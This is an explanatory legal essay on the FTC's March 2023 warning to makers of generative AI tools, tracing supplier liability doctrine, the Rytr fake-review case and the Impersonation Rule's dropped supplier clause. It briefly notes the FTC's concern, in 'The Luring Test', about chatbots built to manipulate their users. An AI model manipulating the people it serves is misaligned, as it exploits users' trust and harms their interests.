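# The FTC's March 2023 warning to makers of generative AI tools that can deceive

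## What the March 2023 post said and what authority it had

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law in the United States. On 20 March 2023 it published *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones: AI deception for sale*, a short post on its Business Blog, where staff explain the law to companies. Michael Atleson, a staff attorney in the Division of Advertising Practices, wrote the post. He warned that a company can break the law by making or selling a tool that others use to deceive people, even if the company never deceives anyone itself.

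The post covered chatbots, software for deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered video, images or audio of a person doing or saying something they did not) and software for voice clones (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, built from recordings of them). Atleson wrote that fraudsters could use chatbots to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to their target), produce fake websites and reviews, or help with malware. They could use voice clones for imposter scams and extortion. Jerry Bui, a managing director at the consultancy FTI, told the legal news site Above the Law (2023) that about three minutes of audio was enough for a convincing fake call.

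Three weeks earlier, on 27 February, Atleson had published a companion piece, the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, about advertisers who exaggerate what their AI can do or who call a product AI when it isn't. In March he called that the "fake AI problem", and he called the use of AI behind the screen to create or spread deception the "AI fake problem". An exaggerated claim about an AI product is ordinary false advertising, in which the customer believes the company's claim and loses money. By contrast, the seller of a voice-cloning program may describe the product honestly, and the person who loses money may never have bought it or heard of the seller.

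Atleson had made part of the March argument in his February post. He wrote that a company selling an AI product has to know the reasonably foreseeable risks before release, and that it can't excuse itself by blaming an outside developer or calling the technology a black box. In March he extended this duty to foreseeing what other people might do with the product.

Atleson regularly wrote about AI at the agency. The National Consumer Law Center (2023), an advocacy group, credits him with *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, the FTC's June 2022 report to Congress. On 1 May 2023 he followed the March post with "The Luring Test", about chatbots that manipulate their users. He later left the agency and spoke as a former FTC attorney in Near Media's *The $300 Billion Review Fraud Problem*.

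### The law behind the post

Atleson relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Unfairness and deception are separate grounds for a violation, each with its own legal test.

Deception has three elements. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers choose or do.

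A practice can be unfair because it harms consumers, even if it involves no falsehood. The FTC explained in "The Luring Test" that a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. This definition is now in the statute. According to a legal outline from the Practising Law Institute (2025), Congress drew it largely from a 1980 FTC policy statement and added that public policy considerations may not be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

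Under either test, a firm can violate Section 5 without meaning to mislead or injure anyone, and Atleson's argument depends on this.

The post is not law. A company's duties come from the statute, from rules that the Commission adopts after public notice and comment, and from orders against that company. A staff blog post goes through none of those procedures. According to a notice on the FTC's blog, the blog's purpose is to inform readers about the agency's activity and help them avoid fraud and bad business practices. If the FTC sued a toolmaker, it would have to prove the elements of deception or unfairness, and showing that the company had ignored Atleson's advice would not be enough. A court would also have little reason to defer to his reading. One attorney's post has less authority than an FTC policy statement, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has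 argued that even the FTC's later policy statement on AI is unlikely to receive substantial deference from judges, because it is guidance.

The sanctions for a first offence were also milder than the post's tone might suggest. In advertising cases the basic administrative remedy is an order to stop. Until 2021 the FTC could also sue in federal court under Section 13(b) of the Act to recover money for victims, but the Supreme Court ended that use in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Samuel Levine, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, called the ruling a "major blow" in his 2023 speech *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*.

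### The central sentence

Atleson wrote that the FTC Act's ban on deceptive or unfair conduct "can apply" to companies that "make, sell, or use" a tool if it is "effectively designed to deceive", whether or not deception is the tool's "intended or sole purpose".

"Make, sell, or use" covers three positions in the supply chain, and the law treats them differently. A business that uses a deepfake to mislead its own customers commits plain deception, which needed no new warning. The maker of a voice-cloning program is harder to hold liable for deception because the scammer, not the maker, makes the false representation to the victim of a scam call. The FTC needs a rule that connects the supply of the tool to the lie. Case law provides one in means-and-instrumentalities liability, under which a party who hands others the means to deceive the public can itself violate Section 5. This doctrine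 is the best legal support for Atleson's sentence, but the post never uses the phrase "means and instrumentalities" or names another doctrine.

"Effectively designed to deceive" is the hardest part to interpret. The word "effectively" shifts the question from whether a designer set out to build an instrument of fraud to what the product does in practice. Atleson did not say how to judge that. He might have meant only products whose features serve little purpose except deception, such as a generator of fake customer reviews, or anything that produces convincing fakes, which would include a general-purpose chatbot. In "The Luring Test", he described many chatbots as "effectively built to persuade", though their makers present them as sources of information, advice or companionship. If "effectively" has the same sense in both posts, the wider reading is more natural, but that is weak evidence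 for the meaning of a legal standard.

The last clause means that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it did not intend to deceive, or merely by pointing to lawful uses. The first point follows from the tests themselves. The second matters more, because nearly every generative AI product has both lawful and unlawful uses, and Atleson himself allowed that some of these tools may be beneficial. He did not say how much a lawful use should count, but it has to count for something under the unfairness test, which weighs benefits to consumers.

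Atleson still distinguished fake AI from AI fakes in a talk a year later, according to Holland & Knight's *An FTC Official Speaks About the Regulation of AI Technology* (2024). The law firm's summary describes the second category as AI "solely deployed to deceive" the consumer. That wording is much narrower than the March 2023 sentence and would exclude most dual-use tools. Because it is a paraphrase, it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

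### The four questions

Atleson then asked companies four questions. The first three were for firms that develop or offer the tools, and the fourth was for advertisers.

He began with whether a company should be making or selling the product at all. From the design stage onward, he wrote, the company should consider the reasonably foreseeable ways people could misuse the product for fraud or other harm, and then ask whether the risks are high enough to keep it off the market. He borrowed the point from the mathematician in *Jurassic Park*, who scolds executives for asking only whether they could. He gave no threshold for that risk. Nine days later, the law firm Arnold & Porter offered one in *Another Month, Another FTC Warning About AI Deceptions* (2023), advising companies to hold a product back if the risks that remain after mitigation exceed either its benefits or the company's own tolerance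 for risk. The law firm added the comparison with benefits, which is sound because the unfairness test requires the same comparison.

A company that decides to go ahead should take all reasonable precautions before release. Atleson considered it inadequate to warn customers or require them to disclose their use of AI, because neither deters someone who already means to commit fraud. He wanted safeguards to be "durable, built-in features", not later bug fixes or optional settings that third parties can alter or remove. Taken strictly, this standard is very demanding for developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the safeguards away. Atleson recommended no particular technique, and the indelible watermarks and labels in Arnold & Porter's advice are the law firm's suggestion. He asked makers of helpful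 tools to consider whether the product needs to emulate a human or would work as well if it looked and talked like a bot.

In the same passage, Atleson pointed out that the FTC had already sued businesses for releasing potentially harmful technologies without reasonable measures to prevent consumer injury. This is the language of unfairness, a second legal basis for pursuing a toolmaker that does not require attributing the scammer's lie to it. Voice-cloning fraud fits the unfairness test fairly well. The money lost is a substantial injury, and a parent who hears what sounds like their own child on the telephone cannot reasonably avoid it. Causation is the difficult part, because a criminal chose to commit the fraud, and Atleson did not explain when the toolmaker has also caused the harm.

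His third question was whether companies rely too much on detection after release. Researchers were getting better at spotting AI-generated video, images and audio, he wrote, while text remained harder. But the researchers were in an arms race with the companies that build the generators, and a fraudster has often moved on by the time anyone identifies the fake. He added that consumers should not have to work out whether someone is using a generative tool to scam them. WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies of the Potentially Deceptive Uses of AI Tools* (2023) went further than Atleson and put the burden on companies to determine whether a tool is being used to deceive. Six weeks after the March post, in "The Luring Test", Atleson did tell firms to monitor the actual use and impact of tools after deploying them.

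In his fourth question, Atleson turned to advertisers for the first time and asked whether they were misleading people about what they see, hear or read. Celebrity deepfakes had begun to appear in advertisements. He warned that misleading consumers with what he called doppelgängers, such as fake dating profiles, phony followers, deepfakes and chatbots, could lead to FTC enforcement and in some cases already had. The legal basis is much firmer here than in the rest of the post, because the advertiser shows the fake to its own audience and no question of a supplier's liability arises.

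### Reception in 2023 and the deletions of 2025

Law firms passed the warning on to clients within days, and most of them took it as a sign of where the agency would look next. Arnold & Porter was the most explicit about supplier liability, writing that the FTC or other regulators may try to hold a company liable if criminals defraud people with fakes from its tool and the company has not made the fakery obvious. WilmerHale was more reserved, reminding readers that the FTC can act against conduct it views as unfair or deceptive. A Fox Rothschild commentary on JD Supra compared the call for built-in safeguards to European law, namely data protection by design in the General Data Protection Regulation and the audits in the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. Fenwick's *FTC Takes Aim Against Deceptive AI Practices* treated the post as an expansion of the February guidance and tied it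 to the viral fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer coat. National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence* was the bluntest, describing Atleson's advice on foreseeable risks as a very broad statement that gives the FTC wide latitude in enforcement. That breadth is the post's main problem for a company trying to work out whether its own product is "effectively designed to deceive".

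Senior officials repeated the message, which gave it more weight than a lone staff post would have had. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, agreed that AI could "turbocharge" fraud and said that wrongdoing should put companies "on the hook for FTC action", as Above the Law reported. In September Levine, the head of consumer protection, told an advertising industry conference that anyone who uses AI to defraud the public, or helps others to do so, can be liable under the FTC Act, the Telemarketing Sales Rule or other laws that the agency enforces. That is very close to Atleson's claim about toolmakers, although Levine attached the usual disclaimer that the views were his own. His mention of the telemarketing rule is significant because that rule expressly covers assisting and facilitating another's violation, which Section 5 does not mention.

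The FTC's treatment of its own guidance then changed with its leadership. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) still listed the "AI and Your Business" posts, the series that includes the March 2023 post, among its accomplishments on AI. Two months later, under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it removed four years' worth of business guidance posts, over 300 in all according to Fudzilla's *FTC censors anti-big tech posts from archives* (2025). The deleted material included consumer protection information about AI, according to WIRED, which broke the story and is quoted by Common Dreams. A January 2025 post on AI by the Office of Technology and Atleson's old division also disappeared, and Common Dreams found an error message at its address.

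Atleson's post falls within both the period and the subject of the March deletions, so the FTC probably removed it, though this is not proof. The text survives because other organisations copied it in full, including the Society of Citizens Against Relationship Scams, a nonprofit for fraud victims, which republished it as *AI Is Already Changing Everything In Scams And Fraud*. Deleting the staff post would not change anyone's legal duties, because it created none. Section 5 still prohibits the same conduct as in 2023, and the statute and case law determine how far it applies to suppliers of deceptive tools.

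## When the supplier of a tool is liable for its users' deception

The rule that a supplier can violate Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922). Winsted sold knitted underwear to shops in cartons labelled "Natural Wool", "Australian Wool" or "Natural Merino". None of it was all wool, and some contained as little as 10%. The company argued that retailers understood such labels and so were not deceived, and that it was not responsible if some of them deceived their own customers. The court of appeals apparently accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court rejected it. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that anyone who furnishes another with "the means of consummating a fraud" is a wrongdoer, and that this had long been part of the law of unfair competition.

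The case is an imperfect precedent for a software company. It concerned unfair methods of competition, and courts only later applied its principle to deceptive practices, which Section 5 prohibits separately. The false labels were also Winsted's own. Brandeis blamed the deception mainly on their wording, not on dishonest retailers, and a voice-cloning program carries no such label.

### Three routes to liability

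The FTC's December 2025 *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended a case against an AI writing service called Rytr, sorted the later cases into three situations in which a supplier may be liable, without ruling out others.

A supplier can be liable for giving a seller deceptive marketing material that the seller then uses on the public. Regina, a maker of floor polishers and vacuum cleaners, gave retailers "suggested list prices", which they printed in newspaper advertisements beside a lower sale price. Shops rarely charged the list price, as Regina knew, so the advertised savings were largely fictitious. In *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Kalodner (1963) held the company responsible even for advertisements it had not helped to pay for. He wrote that the FTC had to prove only that deception was possible, not that Regina intended it. The order he upheld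 was narrower, barring only list prices that Regina knew or had reason to know were above the usual prices.

The Commission's second category is inherently deceptive products, and its example is the Eighth Circuit's *Gellman v. FTC* (1961). Gellman Brothers of Minneapolis sold punch boards through a catalogue. A customer in a shop paid to punch a slip out of the board and won merchandise if the number on it was lucky. The judges treated it as settled law that selling such boards violated Section 5. But they objected to the boards because selling goods by lottery went against public policy, which would be true even if no customer was misled. "Inherently deceptive" is therefore a poor label for these cases, which fit better under a description that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, gave in 2024: products with no purpose apart from facilitating a violation.

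The punch-board courts also had to decide how to treat products that merely could be used in a lottery. The FTC had ordered some makers to stop selling boards that "may be used" in one. In *Consolidated Mfg Co v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952), the Fourth Circuit read such an order as covering only devices designed for that purpose. In *US Printing Novelty Co v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), the D.C. Circuit replaced the FTC's phrase "suitable for use" in a lottery with "designed or intended to be used". But a maker could not avoid an order by leaving its boards blank. In *Gay Games v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), Judge Phillips upheld an order against a company that printed instructions on some boards and left spaces on others for buyers to write their own, because lottery selling was the only use for either kind.

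Atleson's phrase "effectively designed to deceive" falls between the FTC's test of suitability and the courts' test of design. The punch-board cases are also shaky precedent. In *Marco Sales Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, a later court wrote that it would be "extremely reluctant" to condemn the boards if the question were new.

For general-purpose software, the most important basis for liability is that the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person it supplies will use the product to violate Section 5. The Commission cites the Waltham Watch Company, which in 1957 acquired the name of a famous Massachusetts watchmaker but made no clocks itself. It licensed the name to David Singer, who sold German clocks and recruited distributors by promising them the backing of a 109-year-old firm. Waltham's officers heard many complaints about him but did nothing for months, and they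 cancelled the license more than two months after the FTC had begun its case.

Judge Duffy (1963), in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that Waltham could not "sit back and ignore the complaints". He did not say that Waltham would have been innocent without the complaints. He stated the law without a knowledge requirement, saying that those who put the means of misleading the public into other people's hands are themselves guilty. The case is good authority that knowledge is enough for liability, but weaker authority that the FTC has to prove it.

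### Direct liability or aiding and abetting

It is unclear whether a supplier in these cases commits deception itself or helps someone else commit it. The FTC's power may depend on the answer, because Section 5 does not mention aiding and abetting. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to read liability for aiding and abetting into a securities fraud statute that also did not mention it.

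FTC commissioners disagreed about when a supplier is liable for its customers' deception in a settlement with Shell Oil. Shell sold an ingredient for fuel additives and gave its customers promotional material about a test in which a car gained 32 feet, or two car lengths, while accelerating from 15 to 70 miles per hour. The test car had run on treated fuel for 5,000 miles, but drivers typically added the finished products to a single tank. Two additive companies put the 32-foot claim on their packaging anyway. *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000) concluded that Shell had probably violated Section 5. It argued that the originator of a misleading claim is liable if it passes the claim on with "knowledge or reason to expect" that it may deceive consumers.

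Swindle (2000), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle in Shell Oil Company, Inc*, replied that means-and-instrumentalities liability is direct liability, so a company is liable only for its own misrepresentations, even when they reach the public through someone else. He thought the additive companies had made their own claims after Shell told them to assess their own products. In his view, Shell was therefore at most an aider and abettor, and the FTC might have no power to pursue it after *Central Bank*.

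The punch-board cases are hard to reconcile with Swindle's view. The makers of blank boards made no representations to anyone, but Judge Phillips held them liable because they "aid, abet and induce" the violations of others. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the doctrine becomes "less coherent the closer one looks". He pointed out that the FTC had called it direct liability in 2024 but had told Congress in 2008 that it was a way to reach "secondary actors". If Swindle is right, a toolmaker that makes no false statements is not liable under this doctrine, whatever it knows about its users. The Commission kept both lines of cases on its list in 2025 without reconciling them.

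### The Rytr case

Rytr LLC sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and story plots. It took in $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited text. From April 2021, one use case was "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a tone, typed a few keywords or a title, and received a finished review to copy.

On 25 September 2024 the Commission voted 3–2 to accuse Rytr of violating Section 5 and to accept a settlement. Lina Khan, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya voted in favor, and Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. The FTC's *Complaint* contains one count of furnishing the means and instrumentalities to deceive and one count of unfairness.

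The majority's best point was that the software invented details. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr produced a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had supplied none of those details, so anyone who posted the review would almost certainly be posting something false. The majority also had usage figures from Rytr's own records, which show volumes of reviews that are very hard to explain by honest use. Twenty-four subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

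The majority concluded from this that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use" and that its likely only use was to help subscribers post fake reviews. It reasoned that shoppers would waste money on products that did not match the reviews, and that honest competitors would lose sales. Shoppers could not avoid the harm, in its view, because they could not tell fake reviews from real ones. The majority saw no legitimate public benefit in a service that generates unlimited false reviews to weigh against these harms.

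The remedy was fairly narrow. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Rytr could no longer sell any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. It could keep its other use cases. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 finalized the ban, which lasts 20 years. Rytr paid nothing under the order and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

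Both dissenters objected that the majority had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had published. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, accused the majority of treating drafts as finished reviews. She asked why Rytr would offer up to three variants to compare if it expected users to post them blindly. The lack of a published example is the weakest part of the majority's case, which would have been much stronger if staff had traced even one of those 83,000 reviews to a website. It doesn't defeat the case in principle, because the legal test for deception is whether a practice is likely to mislead, and Holyoak granted in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

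Ferguson emphasized that the feature had lawful uses, since a customer could draft an honest review with it and correct whatever the software got wrong. If a possible unlawful use were enough for liability, he argued, the makers of pencils, paper and word processors would also be violating Section 5. He cited copyright law, where the Supreme Court in *Sony* (1984) allowed the sale of Betamax video recorders because they were capable of substantial lawful uses, even though people could also use them to copy broadcasts illegally. In *Grokster* (2005), by contrast, the Court held file-sharing companies liable because they had distributed their software with the aim of promoting infringement. Ferguson also argued that the majority's theory threatened free speech, since it would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review in it.

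The pencil comparison works better against a broad reading of Atleson's post than against this complaint. Pencils are not sold as review generators, and they do not make up details such as a dog. Ferguson's point about speech is stronger. Kalodner rejected a First Amendment defense in *Regina*, but Regina was distributing its own fictitious prices, while Rytr was helping other people write.

Holyoak disputed the unfairness count. She saw no likely injury without published reviews, and she thought the majority had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid, which saves time and may bring in honest reviews that customers would not otherwise have written. A draft that mentions reduced shedding might even remind a dog owner that the shedding had got worse, and the owner could write that instead. She also thought a ban on the whole service went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, and she warned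 against using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject.

Ferguson's dissent leaves more room for supplier liability than his pencil example suggests. He wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the feature had no legitimate use, or almost none. (He quoted the majority's allegation without the word "reasonable", which makes it sound harder to prove.) He also accepted that the supplier of a dual-use tool can be liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the recipient will use the tool to violate Section 5, a standard the FTC had also proposed for suppliers under its Impersonation Rule. But he ended the same discussion by writing that the government must at least show that the defendant "knew" he was participating in a violation. That standard is stricter, because a company that ignores obvious warning signs has reason to know about a fraud but may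 not actually know about it.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC then set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, with the company's consent, in a 2–0 vote by Ferguson and Mark Meador. They found that Rytr had supplied no deceptive marketing material, that its product had legitimate uses, and that the majority behind the original order had never alleged "actual or constructive knowledge" of violations by users. By including constructive knowledge, they adopted the wider of Ferguson's two standards. They also rejected the unfairness count, for much the same reasons as Holyoak.

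The finding on knowledge is the most debatable, since a company whose records show one account generating 83,000 reviews arguably has reason to ask why. No court ruled on the case, so a future Commission could try the theory again.

### The same tests applied to a voice cloner

Suppose a company sells software that clones a voice from a short recording, and markets it to people who want to pose as tax officials on the telephone. The company is liable on almost any theory, and its product is "effectively designed to deceive" on every reading of that phrase. The product as sold has no use except deception, and the company's advertising proves that it knows what its customers intend. If it also supplies a script for the calls, it is passing on deceptive material for others to use, as Regina did. The practice is also unfair, because no benefit offsets the victims' losses.

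A company might sell a voice cloner to anyone, for audiobooks, dubbing and so on, without checking that the person in the recording has consented. Means-and-instrumentalities liability probably does not reach this company. The user chooses the voice and writes the words, so the company has supplied no false statement, and the software has plenty of lawful uses. The company surely knows that some customer will commit fraud, but Ferguson's test concerns what the company knows about the particular person it supplies.

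A company that sells voice cloning without a consent check might be liable for unfairness, depending on which practice the FTC weighs. The FTC would have a much better case if it weighed the lack of a check rather than the sale of voice cloning itself, because voice cloning has large benefits, while omitting the check only saves the company and its customers money and trouble. In the Rytr order the Commission weighed the usefulness of the whole tool, so the company would probably be safe today. It would not be safe under a broad reading of Atleson's March 2023 post, which extends to tools for which deception is not the "intended or sole purpose".

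The company's position changes if a bank sends it recordings of fraudulent calls and identifies the account that made them. If the company keeps serving that account, it is doing what Waltham did with Singer, and Duffy's opinion suggests that it cannot wait months to act. It would be liable for what it then enables that customer to do, but not for frauds by customers it has no reason to suspect. If the bank's report were vaguer, the company might have "reason to know" of the fraud without it being clear that it "knew", so liability could depend on which standard applies. The argument that the company's conduct is unfair is also stronger here, because closing one fraudulent account would not harm honest users.

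The post supports the same result by different reasoning. Atleson wanted safeguards in place before release, whereas under *Waltham* a supplier's clearest duty begins when it receives warnings. The difference is large for a developer that lets customers download the whole model, because it has no account to close and a warning that comes after the download may be too late to make it liable for having supplied the tool.

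### The FTC's position in 2026

When the FTC set the Rytr order aside, it promised to keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law or who deceive consumers about what their AI can do. A company that honestly describes a tool that other people misuse is in neither group, but the FTC could still pursue it on the ground that it knew of the misuse.

The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI deals with companies that distort their own systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, not with suppliers whose users deceive others. Such distortion would be ordinary deception of a company's own customers. According to Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, an executive order of 11 December 2025 gave the FTC 90 days to publish a statement on Section 5 and state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The FTC missed that deadline. It published a proposal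 on 1 July 2026 and took comments until 31 July, but does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

The Commission remains interested in intermediaries. In September 2026 it asked for comment on whether to update the Impersonation Rule or take other action to address ad-optimization practices that may help impersonation scams, Newsroom America reported. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News.

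## The impersonation rule and the supplier clause that was dropped

The FTC also tried to write supplier liability into a regulation. Its Impersonation Rule, in force since 1 April 2024, forbids posing in commerce as a government body or a business. The agency drafted two versions of a clause that would have extended the rule to impostors' suppliers, but adopted neither.

### Why the FTC wanted a rule

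When the FTC proposed the rule, it acknowledged that posing as the tax office to steal money already violated Section 5 of the FTC Act. But the agency had lacked a practical way to recover the money since April 2021, when the Supreme Court's *AMG Capital* ruling ended 40 years of refund suits under Section 13(b). The ruling left the agency relying on Section 19, under which the procedure depends on whether the defendant has broken a rule.

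To get refunds when no rule has been broken, the FTC must win a case in its own administrative court and survive any appeal. It then has to file a second case in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC's example was Telebrands, which sold a weight-loss device called Ab Force. The agency filed its complaint in 2003, and the company agreed to pay $7 million in 2009. If the defendant has broken a rule, the FTC can go directly to federal court for refunds. It can also seek civil penalties, which it cannot get for a first violation of Section 5 alone. In April 2025 the FTC gave the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation.

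Older rules already covered impersonation, but only in a few settings such as telemarketing and mortgage relief. Between January 2018 and June 2022, the FTC received 338,393 complaints about government and business impostors who made contact by email, social media, online advertisements, websites or apps. The older rules would seldom have applied to these cases, in which victims reported losing about $599 million. The agency did not expect a new rule to deter many criminals, since research suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty.

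### The 2022 clause and the fear of strict liability

The FTC published its first draft of the impersonation rule in October 2022. Section 461.4 would have made it unlawful to provide "the means and instrumentalities for a violation" of the bans on impersonating governments and businesses. The agency's example was someone who makes fake Internal Revenue Service (IRS) special agent badges and sells them to others, who use them to pose as agents of the federal tax agency.

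The clause did not require the supplier to know anything. In its explanation, the FTC quoted the standard from the Shell case, "knowledge or reason to expect" that consumers may be deceived, but left those words out of the clause. The FTC also declined to cover everyone who assists an impostor, because Congress had authorized that for the Telemarketing Sales Rule but not for rules made under the FTC Act.

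More than 20 of the 78 comments on the draft dealt with the supplier clause, according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). The clause's firmest supporters wanted the FTC to adopt it unchanged, arguing that many scammers work abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but depend on US payment processors and internet providers. Telephone industry data support the claim that many scammers work abroad. USTelecom, a trade association that traces illegal calls, had told the FTC that most of the scam calls it tracked came from other countries, including India, Pakistan and Mexico.

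Most commenters accepted the idea of supplier liability but wanted limits on it. They mainly feared strict liability, under which a company could be liable for a customer's fraud that it had no way of knowing about. USTelecom asked the FTC to write "knowledge or reason to expect" into the clause to protect companies that carry fraudulent traffic unintentionally. NetChoice's *Comment regarding FTC Business Impersonation Rule Comment* (2022) made a similar request on behalf of internet companies. It warned that platforms might otherwise have to collect more personal data to verify their users, which would threaten anonymous speech.

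Two groups wanted much stricter conditions for supplier liability. NCTA, the cable industry's association, argued that a supplier should be liable only if what it supplied was itself deceptive, such as a counterfeit, and the supplier actually knew that someone would use it for impersonation. An anti-abuse group of messaging and security companies wanted proof of bad faith as well.

The fear of strict liability was reasonable but somewhat overstated. To obtain civil penalties for breaking such a rule, the FTC must show that the defendant knew its conduct was deceptive or unfair and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances made this clear. A company that did not suspect its customer's fraud would probably have escaped penalties even under the 2022 wording. But the FTC can seek refunds without showing this, and they could ruin a payment processor that had handled millions of dollars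 for a scammer.

The FTC left the supplier clause out of the final rule, which Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya approved 3–0 in February 2024. The agency said the clause needed more analysis and that it knew of no other rule containing a means-and-instrumentalities violation.

### The 2024 clause and Khan's example

On 1 March 2024, the day the final rule appeared, the FTC proposed a replacement supplier clause in a supplemental notice with the same title as the rule, the Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). The proposed section 461.5 would have forbidden providing goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that they "will be used" for unlawful impersonation. The notice also proposed a ban on impersonating individuals, and the supplier clause would have covered that too.

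The new wording gave USTelecom and NetChoice most of what they had asked for. It was close to the state attorneys general's proposal at the start of the process, which would have made companies liable if they gave impostors substantial assistance and knew, or should have known, about the fraud. But it did not satisfy NCTA. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than actual knowledge, and "goods or services" covers ordinary products. The phrase "means and instrumentalities" remained only in the heading. The revision narrowed the range of suppliers who could be liable, but made it clearer that what they supplied need not be deceptive in itself.

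The FTC was not entirely consistent about whether the knowledge requirement was new. It said that "know or have reason to know" reflected current law, but noted in a footnote to the same notice that it does not always allege knowledge when it accuses a company of supplying the means to deceive. It listed three cases in which it had not, including one against CyberSpy Software.

Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, said the clause would reach, for example, the developer of an AI tool "designed to generate deepfakes of IRS officials" if the developer knew or should have known that scammers would use it to deceive people about their taxes. She argued that liability should fall on the "upstream actors best positioned to halt" the misuse. The tool is a modern equivalent of the fake badge, and the case is easy because the maker would already be violating Section 5. Section 461.5 would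 have added the threat of civil penalties for a first offense and a quicker route to refunds.

A general-purpose voice cloner is a harder case, and the result depends on how a court would read "will be used". The company might need reason to suspect a particular customer, as Waltham had with its clock seller, or it might be enough that some customer is almost certain to commit fraud. The FTC encouraged the broader reading in a press release. It asked whether the rule should cover a firm "such as an AI platform that creates images, video, or text" if the firm has reason to know that its service "is being used" to harm people through impersonation. Any large AI company arguably has that knowledge in a general way.

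### Why the FTC dropped it

Technology companies and their allies objected to the new clause, and six of them asked for a hearing. The FTC listed the disputed facts in the Federal Register (2024). The Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association asked whether the clause would require companies to police misuse of their products, what that would cost, and whether it would discourage useful new tools. TechFreedom, a think tank, challenged the "reason to know" standard. It also asked whether the clause would apply to AI tools covered by Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide.

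Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, disputed with good reason the FTC's statement that the amendments would create no compliance costs. A company that is liable for what it has reason to know will spend money on reading complaints and investigating suspicious accounts. The FTC could reply that Section 5 already required this, but a possible penalty of more than $50,000 per violation would make companies considerably more careful, which was presumably one purpose of the clause.

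The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, objected that the FTC had not documented a single supplier passing on a false or misleading representation, let alone a prevalent practice. The FTC has to address prevalence when it makes a rule of this kind. But the institute was assuming the narrow view of the doctrine that Commissioner Swindle had taken in the Shell case. If supplying a tool with knowledge of the fraud is enough, the relevant evidence is how often companies do that, and the attorneys general had at least named the kinds of business that scammers rely on, including call centers, payment processors and dating websites.

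The FTC never ruled on these arguments. In December 2024, while Khan was still chair, it announced that "after further consideration" it had decided not to proceed with section 461.5 "at this time". It gave no other reason. The FTC reported a 5–0 vote, so the three commissioners who had proposed the clause agreed to shelve it.

The timing suggests that the FTC had a practical motive for dropping the clause, section 461.5. All the disputed facts concerned that section, and if the FTC had accepted any of them as material, opponents could have cross-examined witnesses. Without the clause, it could hold a short hearing on the rule against impersonating individuals, which Andreessen Horowitz and the software association both supported. It scheduled that hearing for 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The commissioners may also have come to doubt the clause itself.

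According to the FTC, dropping the supplier clause did not legalize anything. A company that knowingly equips an impostor can still violate Section 5, but the FTC must use a slow process to obtain refunds and cannot obtain penalties for a first offense. The Telemarketing Sales Rule covers some of these cases because it applies to those who assist fraudulent telemarketers. It probably does not apply when a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild who needs bail money, since that caller is not selling anything.

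### How much people lose to impostors

The FTC based its case for covering individuals on complaints about romance scams and about people posing as relatives or friends. From 2019 through 2023, consumers filed 152,696 reports of family and friend impersonation, with losses of about $339 million, and 307,370 reports of romance scams, with losses of about $4.98 billion. The average loss per romance report was roughly $16,200, but the median in each quarter of 2022 and 2023 was between $1,850 and $2,400, so a minority of victims evidently lost very large sums.

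In June 2026 the FTC announced that people had reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams of all kinds in 2025, up from $2.95 billion in 2024 and nearly three times the figure for 2020. Business imposters took nearly $1 billion of the 2025 total and government imposters about $920 million.

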